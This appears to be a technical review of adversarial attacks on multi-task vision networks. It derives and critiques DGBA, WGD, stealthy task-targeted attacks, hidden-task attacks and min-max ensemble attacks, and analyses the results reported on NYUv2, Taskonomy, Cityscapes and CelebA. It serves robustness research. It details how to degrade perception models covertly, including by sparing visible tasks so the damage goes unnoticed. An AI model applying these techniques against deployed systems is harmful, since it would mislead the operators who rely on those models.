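The derivation starts from average relative accuracy, a measure that researchers use to compare a multi-task model with a baseline. It averages the relative change in each task's accuracy, and here the baseline is the same model before the attack. An attacker can't follow the gradient of a metric such as mIoU, because it depends on predicted labels and so changes in jumps. Zhang and colleagues therefore use each task's loss in place of its metrics, and set out to maximise the average relative rise:

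(1/k) Σᵢ [ Lᵢ(x + δ, yᵢ) − Lᵢ(x, yᵢ) ] / Lᵢ(x, yᵢ)

They write the perturbation as δ = ηβ, where η is the size of the change and β contains −1, 0 or +1 for each pixel value. An image with 300,000 pixel values has 3³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible choices of β, and the network mixes the pixels together, so nobody can search for the best one directly. The next step is to replace each loss by its first-order (straight-line) approximation around x:

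Lᵢ(x + ηβ, yᵢ) − Lᵢ(x, yᵢ) ≈ η Σₚ βₚ · ∂Lᵢ/∂xₚ

where p runs over the pixel values. Putting this into the objective and collecting the terms for each pixel gives

(η/k) Σₚ βₚ cₚ,  with cₚ = Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) · ∂Lᵢ/∂xₚ

This is an integer linear program, meaning that its objective is linear and its variables must be whole numbers. Such programs can be very hard to solve, usually because their constraints tie the variables together, as a limit on the number of changed pixels would. An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so each βₚ can be chosen independently. The best choice is +1 if cₚ is positive, −1 if it is negative, and either value if it is zero. The solution is therefore β = sign(c), which is the step above.

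Zhang and colleagues derive this result by letting βₚ take fractional values and then rounding, and they show that rounding does not make the solution worse. The reasoning is the same as for the fast gradient sign method, applied to a sum of relative losses. Under an L2 budget, which constrains the pixels jointly, the best linear step would be c divided by its L2 norm.

In the four-pixel example, the gradients were g₁ = (6, −4, 5, −3) and g₂ = (−0.2, −0.5, 0.3, 0.4). If the losses are 1.5 and 0.1, then c = (2, −7.7, 6.3, 2), which gives the balanced step (+, −, +, +). This step raises the losses by 8α and 10α relative to their size, while the step from the plain sum would raise them by 12α and 2α. DGBA's increases are therefore more even and have a higher total.

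DGBA takes about as much computation as the summed-loss attack, because the attacker can divide each loss by its current value, held constant, then add the results and compute one gradient of the total. Taking the sign of each task's gradient before adding requires a separate gradient for every task, and the grid search for fixed weights required 36 complete attacks.

The straight-line approximation may be less accurate than the paper claims. Zhang and colleagues bound the curvature that the approximation ignores, and conclude that at ε = 8 it is less than 0.4% of the linear term. But the curvature term sums contributions from pairs of pixels, so its bound should grow with the square of the number of pixels, and theirs grows only in proportion to the number. With 300,000 pixel values, the corrected bound is more than a thousand times the linear term. The true error is surely far smaller than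 that, but the corrected bound does not show that it is negligible.

The paper's results suggest that the losses are not close to linear across the whole perturbation budget. A single full-size DGBA step reached an average ARP of 41.7 on the 25 NYUv2 models, while PGD, which takes short steps and recomputes c each time, reached 92.4. The extra steps would have added little if the losses had been nearly linear. The sign rule exactly solves a linear approximation of the problem, but that approximation describes the model well only over short distances.

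### Analysis: climbing a sum of logarithms

The objective divides by the loss on the clean image, but the published algorithm divides by the loss on the current perturbed image when it computes its direction. The two versions are the same on the first step but are different attacks after that. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this difference, so the analysis below is based on their formulas and is not one of their findings.

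If the clean losses stay in the denominator, the weights never change, and the objective is an ordinary weighted sum of the task losses. On Cityscapes, Guo and colleagues found that fixed weights of this kind did less damage on average than equal weights.

Dividing by the current loss has a different meaning, because

∇ log L = ∇L / L

Each step is therefore a signed gradient step on log L₁ + log L₂ + … + log Lₖ. Raising this sum is the same as raising the product of the losses or their geometric mean. Researchers already minimise this objective when training multi-task models. *Improvable Gap Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (2023) credits it to Navon and colleagues (2022), and *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same identity to put all the task losses on one scale.

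Maximising the logarithms of the losses favours spreading the damage across tasks. Doubling a loss adds the same amount to its logarithm whether the loss goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 5 to 10, so doubling two losses counts as much as quadrupling one. Under the stated objective, doubling two losses adds 200 percentage points before averaging, and quadrupling one adds 300. An attack that maximises the logarithms puts less weight on a task as its loss rises, whereas the stated objective rewards further damage to that task at the same rate however high the loss gets.

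Dividing by the loss lets DGBA correct itself during the attack, because a task loses weight as its loss grows. In the four-pixel example, any weight on task 2 between 7.5 and 30 times task 1's produces the balanced step. DGBA sets this ratio to L₁/L₂, which starts at 15. If the attack raises task 1's loss from 1.5 to 6, the ratio becomes 60 and the next step goes entirely to task 2. If task 2's loss triples instead, the ratio falls to 5 and the next step favours task 1. These calculations assume that the gradients stay fixed. If a task's gradient grows while its loss stays the same, DGBA does not compensate.

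Losses on one scale can still have gradients of very different sizes, so Lin and colleagues take logarithms and then rescale every task's gradient to the same length. Their training results suggest that the logarithm alone helps a neglected task. On the three NYUv2 tasks, a network trained only on surface normals had a mean error of 21.99°. Training on all three tasks with equal weights raised this to 23.57°, although segmentation and depth both improved slightly. Minimising the geometric mean of the losses lowered it to 22.71°.

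The Auto-PGD version of DGBA divides each task's gradient by its current loss to choose a direction, but it measures progress by the sum of the losses, each divided by its clean value. The two can disagree, for example when a step lowers one task's loss from 10 times its clean value to 8 times and raises another's from 1 to 1.5 times. The sum of logarithms rises by 0.18, while the sum of relative losses falls by 1.5. The direction rule favours this step, but Auto-PGD counts it as a failure and doesn't keep the resulting image as its best. If too many steps fail, it halves the step size and returns to an earlier image. Plain PGD has no such test, so the conflict doesn't arise there.

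### Units, added constants and errors near zero

A change of units multiplies a loss and its gradient by the same factor, so DGBA gives the same attack whether depth is in metres or centimetres. Summing a loss over the pixels instead of averaging it also leaves the attack unchanged. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIMS*, list this choice among the common reasons why task losses differ in scale.

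*Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) isolates the effect of measurement units by training two heads to predict the same depth in different units, both with an L1 loss. Under ordinary gradient descent, the unit affected the size of the gradients even though the tasks were identical. Giving each task its own Adam optimiser, which divides its updates by the recent size of the gradient, removed the effect from the whole network.

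Chen and colleagues prove that if their training method applies the same increasing function ψ to every task's loss, and the solution must not depend on the losses' units, then ψ must be a logarithm. For a plain sum of the transformed losses, changing units by multiplying a loss L by c may shift ψ(L) only by a constant, so ψ(cL) − ψ(L) cannot depend on L. Differentiating with respect to L gives c·ψ′(cL) = ψ′(L), and setting L = 1 gives ψ′(c) = ψ′(1)/c, which is the slope of a logarithm. Dividing by the clean loss also cancels the units, but it uses a different function for each task.

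Chen and colleagues also show that a method can ignore units and still find poor solutions. In a toy problem with two tasks, minimising the geometric mean settled on points where both losses could have been lower. This may not carry over to attacks, because they maximise the losses. Driving a single loss towards zero lowers a sum of logarithms without limit, even if the other losses are neglected, whereas raising a single loss increases the sum by less and less.

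Adding a constant to a task's loss changes the attack, because it alters the denominator but not the gradient. For a surface normal with an error of 20°, the loss 1 − cos θ equals 0.06, so DGBA gives it a weight of about 17. The loss 2 − cos θ has the same gradient but gets a weight of about 0.9. With the loss −cos θ, the weight is negative, and DGBA pushes the normals toward greater accuracy. A summed-loss attack would be the same in all three cases.

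Zhang and colleagues describe their loss for normals as "the inverse of cosine similarity", which could mean more than one formula. They leave out an absolute value in the denominator because, they say, their losses are cross-entropy, squared error or absolute error, but that list omits the loss for normals. Reproducing DGBA requires knowing which formula they used.

**Dividing by the loss works well for cross-entropy when the model is confident, but not for the other losses.** A plain sum gives little weight to a head that is 99% sure of the right answer, because its slope is a fortieth of that of a head that is 60% sure. Dividing each slope by its loss gives 0.995 and 0.78, which removes most of the difference. The table shows how the division affects each type of loss for a single prediction. The slopes are with respect to the model's output (the correct class's score, the depth or the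 angle), so they are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Loss | Slope | Slope divided by loss, nearly correct prediction | Slope divided by loss, very wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log p | 1 − p | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |
| L1 error, e | 1 | 1/e, no upper limit | approaches 0 |
| Cosine loss, 1 − cos θ | sin θ | about 2/θ (θ in radians), no upper limit | 0 at 180° |

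Dividing by the loss gives an L1 error of 0.5 a weight of 2 and an error of 0.001 a weight of 1,000. If a model is almost perfect on one L1 task, DGBA may therefore start by attacking mostly that task. In the version that divides by the current loss, this imbalance shrinks as the error grows, and raising the error to 0.01 cuts the weight to 100. Dividing by the clean loss would keep the weight at 1,000 throughout the attack.

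Lin and colleagues avoid division by zero by adding 10⁻⁸ to each loss before taking the logarithm. The published DGBA algorithm doesn't add a constant, and one that small would still allow enormous weights. The loss for a real depth map averages errors over many pixels, so it is unlikely to be exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues also use the L1 loss for sparse outputs such as edges and keypoints, where small losses are more likely.

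### Results on 40 clean models

Zhang and colleagues tested DGBA on 25 NYUv2 models and 15 Tiny-Taskonomy models. The NYUv2 models choose among 40 segmentation classes instead of the usual 13, according to the first version of the paper. The larger number of classes helps to explain their low clean mIoU. On the independent NYUv2 networks, with PGD at ε = 8, DGBA reached an ARP of 73.41, compared with 50.52 for the summed-loss attack.

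Averaging the published scores over all 25 NYUv2 models at ε = 8 gives the following picture:

| Attack | One step | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed loss | 36.2 | 62.5 | 70.1 |
| Best fixed weights from the grid search | – | 73.5 | 98.0 |
| Signs taken before adding | 39.3 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| Depth alone | 38.9 | 87.9 | 108.4 |
| DGBA | 41.7 | 92.4 | 110.2 |

DGBA beat the summed loss on each of these models with all three methods. It also beat the grid-searched weights in 49 of 50 comparisons. The exception was the all-shared model under Auto-PGD, where the grid search scored 109.36 and DGBA 108.57.

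The best weight for segmentation was always the lowest that the grid allowed, so the grid results don't show that changing weights are better than fixed ones in general. DGBA's weights have no such limit. If the loss for normals is 1 − cos θ, DGBA probably gives normals a far larger weight than depth, which is the opposite of the usual grid result. Comparing DGBA with fixed weights set to the inverse of the clean losses would separate the benefit of updating the weights from the benefit of better starting values.

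DGBA's lead over the depth-only attack was much smaller, at 4.4 points with PGD and 1.8 with Auto-PGD. Each published result is a single score without an error range, so it is hard to tell how much of these gaps is noise.

On Tiny-Taskonomy with PGD at ε = 8, DGBA averaged 247.3 over the 15 models, only slightly above the plain sum's 242.9. At ε = 4, the gap widened to 164.0 against 150.1. At ε = 8, Auto-PGD scored lower than PGD on all 15 models, both for DGBA and for the plain sum, so the conflict between DGBA's direction and Auto-PGD's test of progress can't be the main reason for the lower scores.

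Zhang and colleagues also report that DGBA outperformed WGD, which weights tasks by how far their losses have moved.

The paper reports that DGBA is up to 80.41% more effective than the baselines on clean models. This matches the gap between two Auto-PGD scores on one NYUv2 model, 122.50 for DGBA and 42.09 for an attack on segmentation alone. So the figure is a difference in ARP points, and it comes from comparing DGBA with the weakest attack on that model. On the same model, the summed loss scored 75.42 and an attack on depth alone scored 120.39, only 2.11 points below DGBA. Across all 25 models, DGBA's largest lead over the summed loss was 58.08 points.

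DGBA came first in 80 of the paper's 100 NYUv2 comparisons at ε = 8, but its results varied by attack method. It came first in 24 of 25 comparisons with the one-step attack, 16 with PGD, 15 with Auto-PGD and all 25 with Auto-SAGA, a method designed for attacking several separate models. The Auto-SAGA comparisons, however, set DGBA against only the original version of that method and included no depth-only attack. With PGD, DGBA loses on one of the eight models in the main NYUv2 table, but on nine of 25 in the full results.

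### Where a simpler attack scores higher

In every one of these cases on NYUv2, the attack that beat DGBA was the depth-only attack. The clearest case is the all-shared model, where the depth-only attack scored 105.74 with PGD and DGBA scored 88.51. The depth-only attack also beat DGBA on the three models with the next fewest parameters, with both PGD and Auto-PGD. It beat DGBA on fewer models at the smaller budget of ε = 4 (six with PGD and eight with Auto-PGD) than at ε = 8 (nine and ten).

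The way ARP is calculated probably explains much of this. Under Auto-PGD, the depth-only attack on the all-shared model damaged depth by roughly 308%, averaged over five metrics. Three of those metrics are percentages of accurate pixels, which can't fall by more than 100%. The other two, absolute and relative error, must therefore have risen by at least 620% on average, to more than seven times their clean values. ARP includes all of this damage, but DGBA weights depth by the inverse of its L1 loss, so the weight falls to a seventh of its starting value once that loss reaches seven times its clean value.

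The bounded score divides a rise in error by the attacked value. On that model, it would give the depth-only attack no more than 64% averaged over the three tasks, with at most 100% for depth and an average of at most 46% for the other two. DGBA might well have a higher bounded score, but its ARP alone isn't enough to calculate it.

The Tiny-Taskonomy exceptions are harder to explain by the choice of score. On the all-shared model, the summed loss reached 231.08 with PGD, while DGBA reached only 196.07. The summed loss also scored higher on the independent networks, by 282.01 to 274.17. Here Zhang and colleagues use each task's loss as its metric, so ARP is almost exactly the objective from which they derived DGBA. It may differ slightly because DGBA works with the losses on the images under attack, while ARP compares results over the test set. If DGBA had found the best perturbation for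 its stated objective, the summed loss could not have scored 35 points more within the same budget, so the failure must lie mainly in DGBA's search for the perturbation.

The logarithm is a likely cause. On the independent networks, an attack on segmentation alone scored 248.04. That score is an average over five tasks, so the total damage was about 1,240 percentage points. Most of it must come from segmentation, because the tasks share no parameters. If all of it does, the segmentation loss rose to about 13 times its clean value. DGBA's weight on segmentation would then be about a thirteenth of its starting value, while ARP would still count every further rise in full.

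This can't be the whole explanation, because the weights shrink in the same way on every model and DGBA still won on 13 of the 15. Something about the all-shared model must make the discount weaken the attack more. Its tasks may conflict more, so that attacking the other four reduces the damage to segmentation. Running DGBA with the clean losses in the denominator would test the role of the logarithm directly.

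DGBA's lower ARP on this model doesn't necessarily make it the worse joint attack, since attacking segmentation alone scored as high as attacking the sum. DGBA may have damaged the other four tasks more evenly, but the published Tiny-Taskonomy scores combine all five tasks, so they can't show whether it did.

### Attacking models the attacker can't see

In all of these experiments, the attacker could compute gradients on the target model. In a transfer test, Zhang and colleagues created perturbations on the all-shared NYUv2 model at ε = 8 and applied them to seven other models without using those models' gradients, and most of DGBA's advantage disappeared.

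| PGD attack, average ARP over the seven models | Gradients from the target model | Perturbations made on the all-shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Summed loss | 64.3 | 30.5 |
| DGBA | 90.3 | 33.4 |

A lead of 26 points shrank to about 3. On the independent networks, the summed loss scored 25.57, slightly higher than DGBA's 25.14.

Zhang and colleagues state that DGBA had the highest ARP in 18 of 21 settings, but that count is right only if it excludes attacks on single tasks. With the depth-only attack included, DGBA came first in 14. On two of the seven models, the depth-only attack had a higher ARP than DGBA with both PGD and Auto-PGD, by up to about three points.

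The paper also compares the transferred attacks with a direct attack on the all-shared model, but the scores it lists for the direct attack are identical to its results for ε = 4. At the stated budget of ε = 8, DGBA with PGD scored 88.51 on that model, not the listed 69.60, so transferring an attack lowers its score by more than the comparison shows.

The test was also fairly easy for an attack on an unknown system. The seven targets had the same backbone design and dataset as the model Zhang and colleagues used to make the perturbations, and differed in which layers their tasks shared. Even so, with PGD, DGBA's perturbations did only 33% to 42% of the damage that DGBA did with direct access to each target.

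## Weights that follow how each loss has changed

DGBA sets each task's weight from the current size of its loss. The Weighted Gradient Attack (WGD) sets it from how far the loss has moved since the attack began. A stealthy attack, which harms one task and protects the others, also uses these changes but gives the protected tasks negative weights.

### GradNorm, a training method

WGD's weights come from research on training. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2018), in *GradNorm*, wanted all the tasks in a network to learn at similar speeds. To see which ones lag, they compute a loss ratio for each task:

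L̃ᵢ(t) = Lᵢ(t) / Lᵢ(0)

Here Lᵢ(0) is the loss at the start and Lᵢ(t) is the loss after t steps. Losses fall during training, so a low ratio marks a fast learner. Dividing by the average ratio gives the relative rate:

rᵢ(t) = L̃ᵢ(t) / (average of L̃ over the tasks)

Suppose one task's loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and another's to 80%. The average is 50%, so the relative rates are 0.4 and 1.6. GradNorm gives the task at 1.6 a larger gradient so that it catches up. The target for each task is

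Gᵢ → Ḡ · rᵢˢ

where Gᵢ is the L2 norm of the task's weighted gradient at the last layer that the tasks share, Ḡ is the average of these norms, and s sets how strongly the method favours slow learners. With s = 0, every task gets the same gradient norm. With s = 1, the slow task in the example gets four times the norm of the fast one, and with s = 1.5, the value used on NYUv2, it gets eight times.

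At each step, GradNorm compares a task's gradient norm with the target and adjusts the task's weight to narrow the gap, rather than using rᵢ as the weight. A slow task's weight can therefore go down if its gradient is already very large. GradNorm then rescales all the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

In a test with two artificial tasks that differed mainly in scale, by a factor of 100, equal weights kept the model from learning the smaller-scale task. GradNorm corrected this by raising that task's weight. On NYUv2, GradNorm beat equal weights on all three tasks, lowering the depth error from 0.944 to 0.925 metres, the segmentation error from 70.1% to 67.8% and the loss for surface normals from 0.192 to 0.174.

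Chen and colleagues also tested an older training method whose weights behave roughly like 1/Lᵢ. As the losses fell, the weights grew without limit, which raised the overall learning rate and made training worse. DGBA uses the same kind of weight but avoids this problem because its signed step doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights.

### From a lagging task to a damaged one

Ghamizi and colleagues carried the ratio over to attacks, with the aim of reaching every targeted task, including those that contribute little to the joint loss. WGD multiplies each task's gradient by its relative rate. Written as a PGD step, this is

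x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign( r₁∇ₓL₁ + r₂∇ₓL₂ + … + rₖ∇ₓLₖ ) )

The attacker records each task's loss on the clean image as Lᵢ(0). At every step, the attacker divides each task's current loss by Lᵢ(0), then divides the resulting ratio by the average ratio across tasks to get that task's weight. If the attack starts from the clean image, all the ratios are initially 1, so the first step is the same as in the summed-loss attack.

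After that, the formula works against its purpose. Losses rise during an attack, so a high ratio means that the attack has already damaged the task. The paper nevertheless carries over the interpretation used in training, and states that a smaller ratio "implies that task i is faster to perturb". Treating the attack as minimising negative losses doesn't change this, because the two minus signs cancel in the ratio.

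If two tasks have losses that start at 1 and rise to 3 and 1.2, the ratios of current to initial loss average 2.1, so the weights are 3/2.1 = 1.43 and 1.2/2.1 = 0.57. The task whose loss tripled gets 2.5 times the weight of the other. Inverting the ratios and rescaling them to average 1 swaps the two weights.

The difference matters wherever the tasks disagree about a pixel. Suppose the gradient there is +1 for task 1 and −1.5 for task 2:

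| Weights | Combined gradient | Task that the pixel's move favours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (1 and 1) | −0.5 | Task 2 |
| WGD (1.43 and 0.57) | +0.57 | Task 1, already damaged |
| Inverted (0.57 and 1.43) | −1.57 | Task 2, barely damaged |

WGD takes a pixel that the plain sum would have used against the neglected task and uses it against task 1 instead. This raises task 1's loss further, which raises its weight again.

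The formula also shows what WGD maximises, although Ghamizi and colleagues don't derive this. The average ratio divides every weight equally, so it doesn't affect the sign, and what remains for each task is

Lᵢ∇Lᵢ / Lᵢ(0) = ∇( Lᵢ² / 2Lᵢ(0) )

WGD therefore performs gradient ascent on a sum of squared losses, each divided by that loss's clean value. If two tasks both have a clean loss of 1, raising one loss from 3 to 4 adds more than twice as much to this sum as raising the other from 1 to 2. The two increases count equally in a plain sum, while in DGBA's sum of logarithms the increase from 3 to 4 counts less than half as much as the increase from 1 to 2.

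The inverted version gives Lᵢ(0)∇Lᵢ/Lᵢ, which is DGBA's rule with each task's term multiplied by its clean loss. It reduces a task's weight as that task's loss grows, but every weight is 1 at the start, so it still begins with the plain sum. In the four-pixel example, it would reach the balanced step only once task 1's loss had grown by a factor 7.5 times as large as task 2's, while DGBA takes that step from the start.

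WGD also lacks GradNorm's correction for gradient size. The ratio has no units, but the gradient it multiplies does, so WGD is as sensitive to a change of units as the plain sum.

Dividing by the starting loss can also cause problems. GradNorm's ratios mostly stay between 0 and 1 because an untrained network starts with high losses, but an attacker starts from a trained model whose losses may be close to zero. If a head is 99% sure of the right answer and the attack makes it 99% sure of a wrong one, its cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 4.6, a ratio of about 460. WGD would give that task almost all the weight. Averaging over the pixels of a segmentation map makes such extreme ratios less likely.

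This analysis applies to the formula in the paper's main text. The full algorithm is in an appendix. The definition alone doesn't establish whether the experiments used the ratio or its inverse.

### WGD's results on Taskonomy and NYUv2

Ghamizi and colleagues tested their attacks on Taskonomy models that had learned one or two tasks. The PGD results show how badly a plain sum of the losses can work. On a model trained for segmentation and depth, PGD raised the relative depth error by 5.74 when it attacked depth alone, but by only 1.99 when it attacked both tasks. The segmentation figure barely changed, from 0.86 when attacked alone to 0.85 in the joint attack. With WGD, the figures for the same model were 12.86 for depth and 0.91 for segmentation.

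WGD seems to have solved the problem, but it also did far more damage than PGD on models with only one task:

| Model trained on one task | PGD | WGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Depth (z-buffer) | 5.61 | 13.57 | 23.88 |
| Depth (Euclidean) | 6.40 | 15.57 | 20.15 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 18.12 | 19.02 |
| Edges | 22.57 | 90.19 | 81.77 |

With one task, the relative rate is always 1, so WGD's weighting has no effect. WGD must have differed from PGD in some other way, perhaps in the number or size of its steps, so comparing them can't show how much the weights helped.

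The WGD figures may not come from joint attacks. For z-buffer depth, on models trained with equal weights, WGD did 2.2 to 2.8 times as much damage as PGD aimed at depth alone, whatever the second task was, and 2.4 times as much with no second task. Compared with joint PGD, it did 2.3 to 6.5 times as much. Euclidean depth shows the same pattern. An attack on one task with stronger settings would produce a similarly steady multiple of single-task PGD, and the table's caption describes each row as the task "attacked and evaluated". This doesn't prove that WGD attacked only one task, but if it did, its weight was 1 throughout and the table contains no evidence about its weighting rule.

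Auto-PGD was generally stronger than WGD. With equal training weights, Auto-PGD did more damage in 16 of the 20 combinations of main and auxiliary task, WGD did more in three, by at most 0.06, and they tied in one. On the models whose tuned training weights only made them appear robust, WGD did more damage in nine of 20.

Zhang and colleagues later compared WGD with DGBA on their 25 NYUv2 models. WGD had a lower average ARP at every perturbation budget, with both PGD and Auto-PGD, and it damaged the three tasks less evenly. They explain that WGD gives more weight to tasks the attack has already perturbed more, which can strengthen gradient dominance. This matches the formula in the main text. However, DGBA also differs from WGD in its starting weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much of WGD's weakness comes from using the ratio in the wrong direction. Running the inverted version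 of WGD would show that.

### Harming one task and protecting the others

A stealthy attack has the opposite aim for all tasks but one. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* first called its method SMTA and later SMTA². For a target task T, the attacker must

maximise L_T(x + δ, y_T)

subject to Lᵢ(x + δ, yᵢ) ≤ Lᵢ(x, yᵢ) for every other task i

within the usual budget. The constraint is strict, because no other task may have a higher loss than it had on the clean image.

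To use PGD, the method turns the problem into a weighted sum of the task losses, with a positive weight on the target and negative weights on the rest. Maximizing this sum raises the target's loss and lowers the others. If a negative weight is too small in magnitude, the attack still harms that task, and if it is too large, the attack uses its perturbation budget to improve the task's predictions.

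The paper offers two ways to find the weights. In the manual search, the attacker runs a complete attack, increases the size of the weight on any task that got worse, and starts again. The automatic version adjusts the weight of each protected task after every step:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − λᵢ · [ Lᵢ(x + δ, yᵢ) − Lᵢ(x, yᵢ) ]

If a protected task's loss is above its clean value, its weight becomes more negative, and the next step pushes the loss down harder. If the loss is at or below its clean value, the weight moves back up, and λᵢ shrinks by a fixed factor to reduce oscillation. For example, with a weight of −1, a λᵢ of 0.5 and a loss that has risen from 1.0 to 1.4, the new weight is −1.2. The update adds only a few subtractions and multiplications per step, so the total computation is about the same as for ordinary PGD.

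The four-pixel example shows why changing the weights during the attack can help. Task 1 is the target. Attacking it alone raises its loss by 18α per step, but also raises task 2's by 0.2α, which breaks the constraint. The step stays the same until task 2's weight drops below −8. Between −8 and about −16.7, pixel 2 moves the other way, so task 1's loss rises by only 10α per step and task 2's falls by 0.8α. A fixed weight therefore protects task 2 either too little or too much. If the gradients stay the same, four unprotected steps followed by one protected step leave task 2's loss unchanged and raise task 1's by 82α, out of a possible 90α. An update that moves the weight back and forth across −8 can approach this mixture of steps.

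The update closely resembles the method of Lagrange multipliers, which increases a penalty while a solution breaks a constraint and relaxes it while there is room to spare. It has some weaknesses, though:

- Nothing in the published algorithm keeps the weights negative. If a protected task's loss stays low for long enough, its weight could become positive, and the attack would start to harm it.
- λᵢ can shrink but never grow, so after many successful steps the weight hardly reacts to a new violation.
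- The update depends on units. Expressing depth in centimetres multiplies both the weight change and the gradient by 100, so the correction becomes 10,000 times as large unless the attacker also changes λᵢ.

Gradient conflict limits an attack on all tasks at once, but it helps a stealthy attacker who wants to harm task 1 while protecting task 2. At pixels 1 and 4, the direction that harms task 1 also improves task 2, so the attacker doesn't have to protect task 2 separately. Pixels where both losses rise together are difficult because harming task 1 there also harms task 2.

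### How well the protection works

At an L∞ budget of 8/255, whichever NYUv2 task the automatic version targeted, it protected the other two. The table compares it with an ordinary attack that doesn't protect them. The target's result is in bold.

| Attack | Segmentation, mIoU | Depth, absolute error | Normals, mean angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41 |
| Ordinary, on segmentation | **10.11** | 78.36 | 36.23 |
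| SMTA², on segmentation | **12.32** | 39.56 | 23.21 |
| Ordinary, on depth | 14.58 | **240.52** | 41.16 |
| SMTA², on depth | 52.83 | **225.11** | 22.36 |
| Ordinary, on normals | 18.91 | 93.36 | **68.05** |
| SMTA², on normals | 46.93 | 38.03 | **63.29** |

Protecting the other tasks reduced the damage to the target by 6% to 11%. The attack on depth even improved segmentation, from 46.56 to 52.83 mIoU. This is possible because the attacker uses the correct labels to lower the segmentation loss. Without those labels, an attacker would have to protect the model's original predictions instead.

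With one metric per task, the same attack on depth would have an ARP of about 146, even though it improved performance on both other tasks. Judging a stealthy attack requires measuring the damage to the target task and checking separately that no other task got worse.

On Cityscapes, the results depended on the norm. Under L∞, SMTA² harmed its target more than the ordinary attack in all nine comparisons. At 8/255, for example, it raised the disparity error from 81.51 to 1008.44, while the ordinary attack raised it to 824.75. Adding a constraint can't raise the true maximum, because every perturbation that satisfies it was already available to the ordinary attack. The ordinary attack must therefore have fallen well short of the strongest perturbation, at least for disparity, where the loss and the metric measure the same thing.

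Under L2, protection weakened the attack in all six Cityscapes comparisons. At a budget of 10, the ordinary attack raised the disparity error to 1611.60, while SMTA² raised it to 1026.31. Protection also wasn't always perfect. In one L∞ test with an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, an attack on segmentation raised the disparity error slightly, to 81.85.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, weakened the attack but didn't stop it. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack on NYUv2 depth reached an error of 73.72, compared with 225.11 on the undefended model. The paper lists identical clean scores for both models. Adversarial training normally changes clean accuracy, so the scores listed for the defended model may be the undefended model's. If so, the tables don't show exactly how well the attack preserved the defended model's other tasks.

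The paper also compares SMTA² with attacks on separate networks that each perform one task. On NYUv2, at 4/255, the depth error grew by a larger factor on the multi-task model than on the separate network. It rose from 40.57 to 168.69 on the multi-task model, about 4.2 times its starting value, and from 54.57 to 188.74 on the separate network, about 3.5 times. The separate network therefore had the higher error both before and after the attack, even though its relative increase was smaller.

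### Targets the attacker can't see

The stealthy attack needs the target task's loss, but Zhe and colleagues study an attacker who has neither the target task's head nor any labels for it. In their example, a face-recognition system at an entrance also secretly estimates visitors' age and gender. The attacker knows the shared backbone, perhaps because the developer used a public pre-trained model, and has access to the heads of the visible tasks.

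Their attack exploits catastrophic forgetting, the loss of one skill when a network trains on others. The attacker makes a copy of the backbone and trains it further on the visible tasks only, with their heads fixed. The copy B′ tends to lose features that the hidden task needs. The attacker then looks for a perturbation that makes the original backbone B produce the copy's features:

minimise ‖B(x + δ) − B′(x)‖₂

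Some tasks are hard to forget, so a stronger version moves the goal further in the same direction, from B′(x) to B(x) + β · (B′(x) − B(x)), where β is 10 or 20. It can also add the visible tasks' losses, multiplied by a factor γ, to the quantity the attacker minimises. This added term acts like a fixed negative weight in the stealthy attack. The attacker can't measure the damage to the hidden task, so Zhe and colleagues choose the settings by checking that no visible task loses more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.

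They tested this at a budget of 8 on CelebA, a set of face photographs, and DeepFashion, a set of clothing images. The table gives some of the results when the attacker had full access to the visible heads, each of which was a single linear layer:

| Hidden task | Clean accuracy | Imitating B′ | Stronger version, β = 20, γ = 1 | Visible tasks under the stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 92.11% | 49.17% | 30.59% | 99.82% |
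| Wavy hair | 81.20% | 69.28% | 23.73% | 99.80% |
| Wearing lipstick | 93.02% | 88.26% | 38.57% | 99.82% |
| Clothing category | 81.83% | 49.20% | 18.88% | 93.15% |

Imitating the copy hardly affected the lipstick task, but the stronger version worked on all four tasks. The first three tasks have yes-or-no answers, so an accuracy of 23.73% means the head was usually wrong. Anyone who knew about the attack could reverse the head's answers and be right about 76% of the time.

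The penalty on visible losses was important when clothing category was the hidden task. With β = 10 and no penalty, accuracy fell to 16.00% on the hidden task, but also to 36.16% on the visible tasks. With β = 20 and the penalty, accuracy was 18.88% on the hidden task and 93.15% on the visible tasks. An existing attack that disrupts the backbone's features lowered category accuracy to 19.60%, so the main advantage here was protecting the other tasks.

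The accuracies on the visible tasks may be too favourable. On CelebA they often exceed the model's clean accuracy, which Zhe and colleagues attribute to the attacker's additional training data. The attacker used the same 10% of the dataset to train the copy and to create the attacked images, so the copy may have memorised those images' labels. The penalty also uses the correct labels for the visible tasks. Testing on images the copy had never seen would show how much of the protection remains.

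## Maximising the loss of the least damaged task

Unlike DGBA, a min-max attack compares the tasks with each other. It shifts weight towards the task with the lowest loss, so the attacker raises the lowest loss instead of the total loss.

The method comes from attacks on groups of classifiers. An attacker can try to fool every classifier in a group with one perturbation by averaging their losses. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can fool some classifiers almost every time while others still often classify correctly.

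### One perturbation against four classifiers

Wang and colleagues trained four networks on MNIST: a multi-layer perceptron (A), an all-convolutional network (B), the convolutional network LeNet (C) and an enlarged LeNet (D). Each attack took 50 steps within an L∞ budget of 0.2. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack and how often one perturbation fooled all four.

| Weights | A | B | C | D | All four fooled |
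|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.05% | 0.07% | 41.10% | 35.03% | 48.17% |
| Min-max | 2.47% | 0.37% | 7.39% | 5.81% | 90.16% |

With equal weights, C was still right on 41.10% of the images, so the attack could not have fooled all four on more than 58.90%. The min-max attack's success rate was on average 0.86 points lower against A and B than with equal weights, and 31.47 points higher against C and D.

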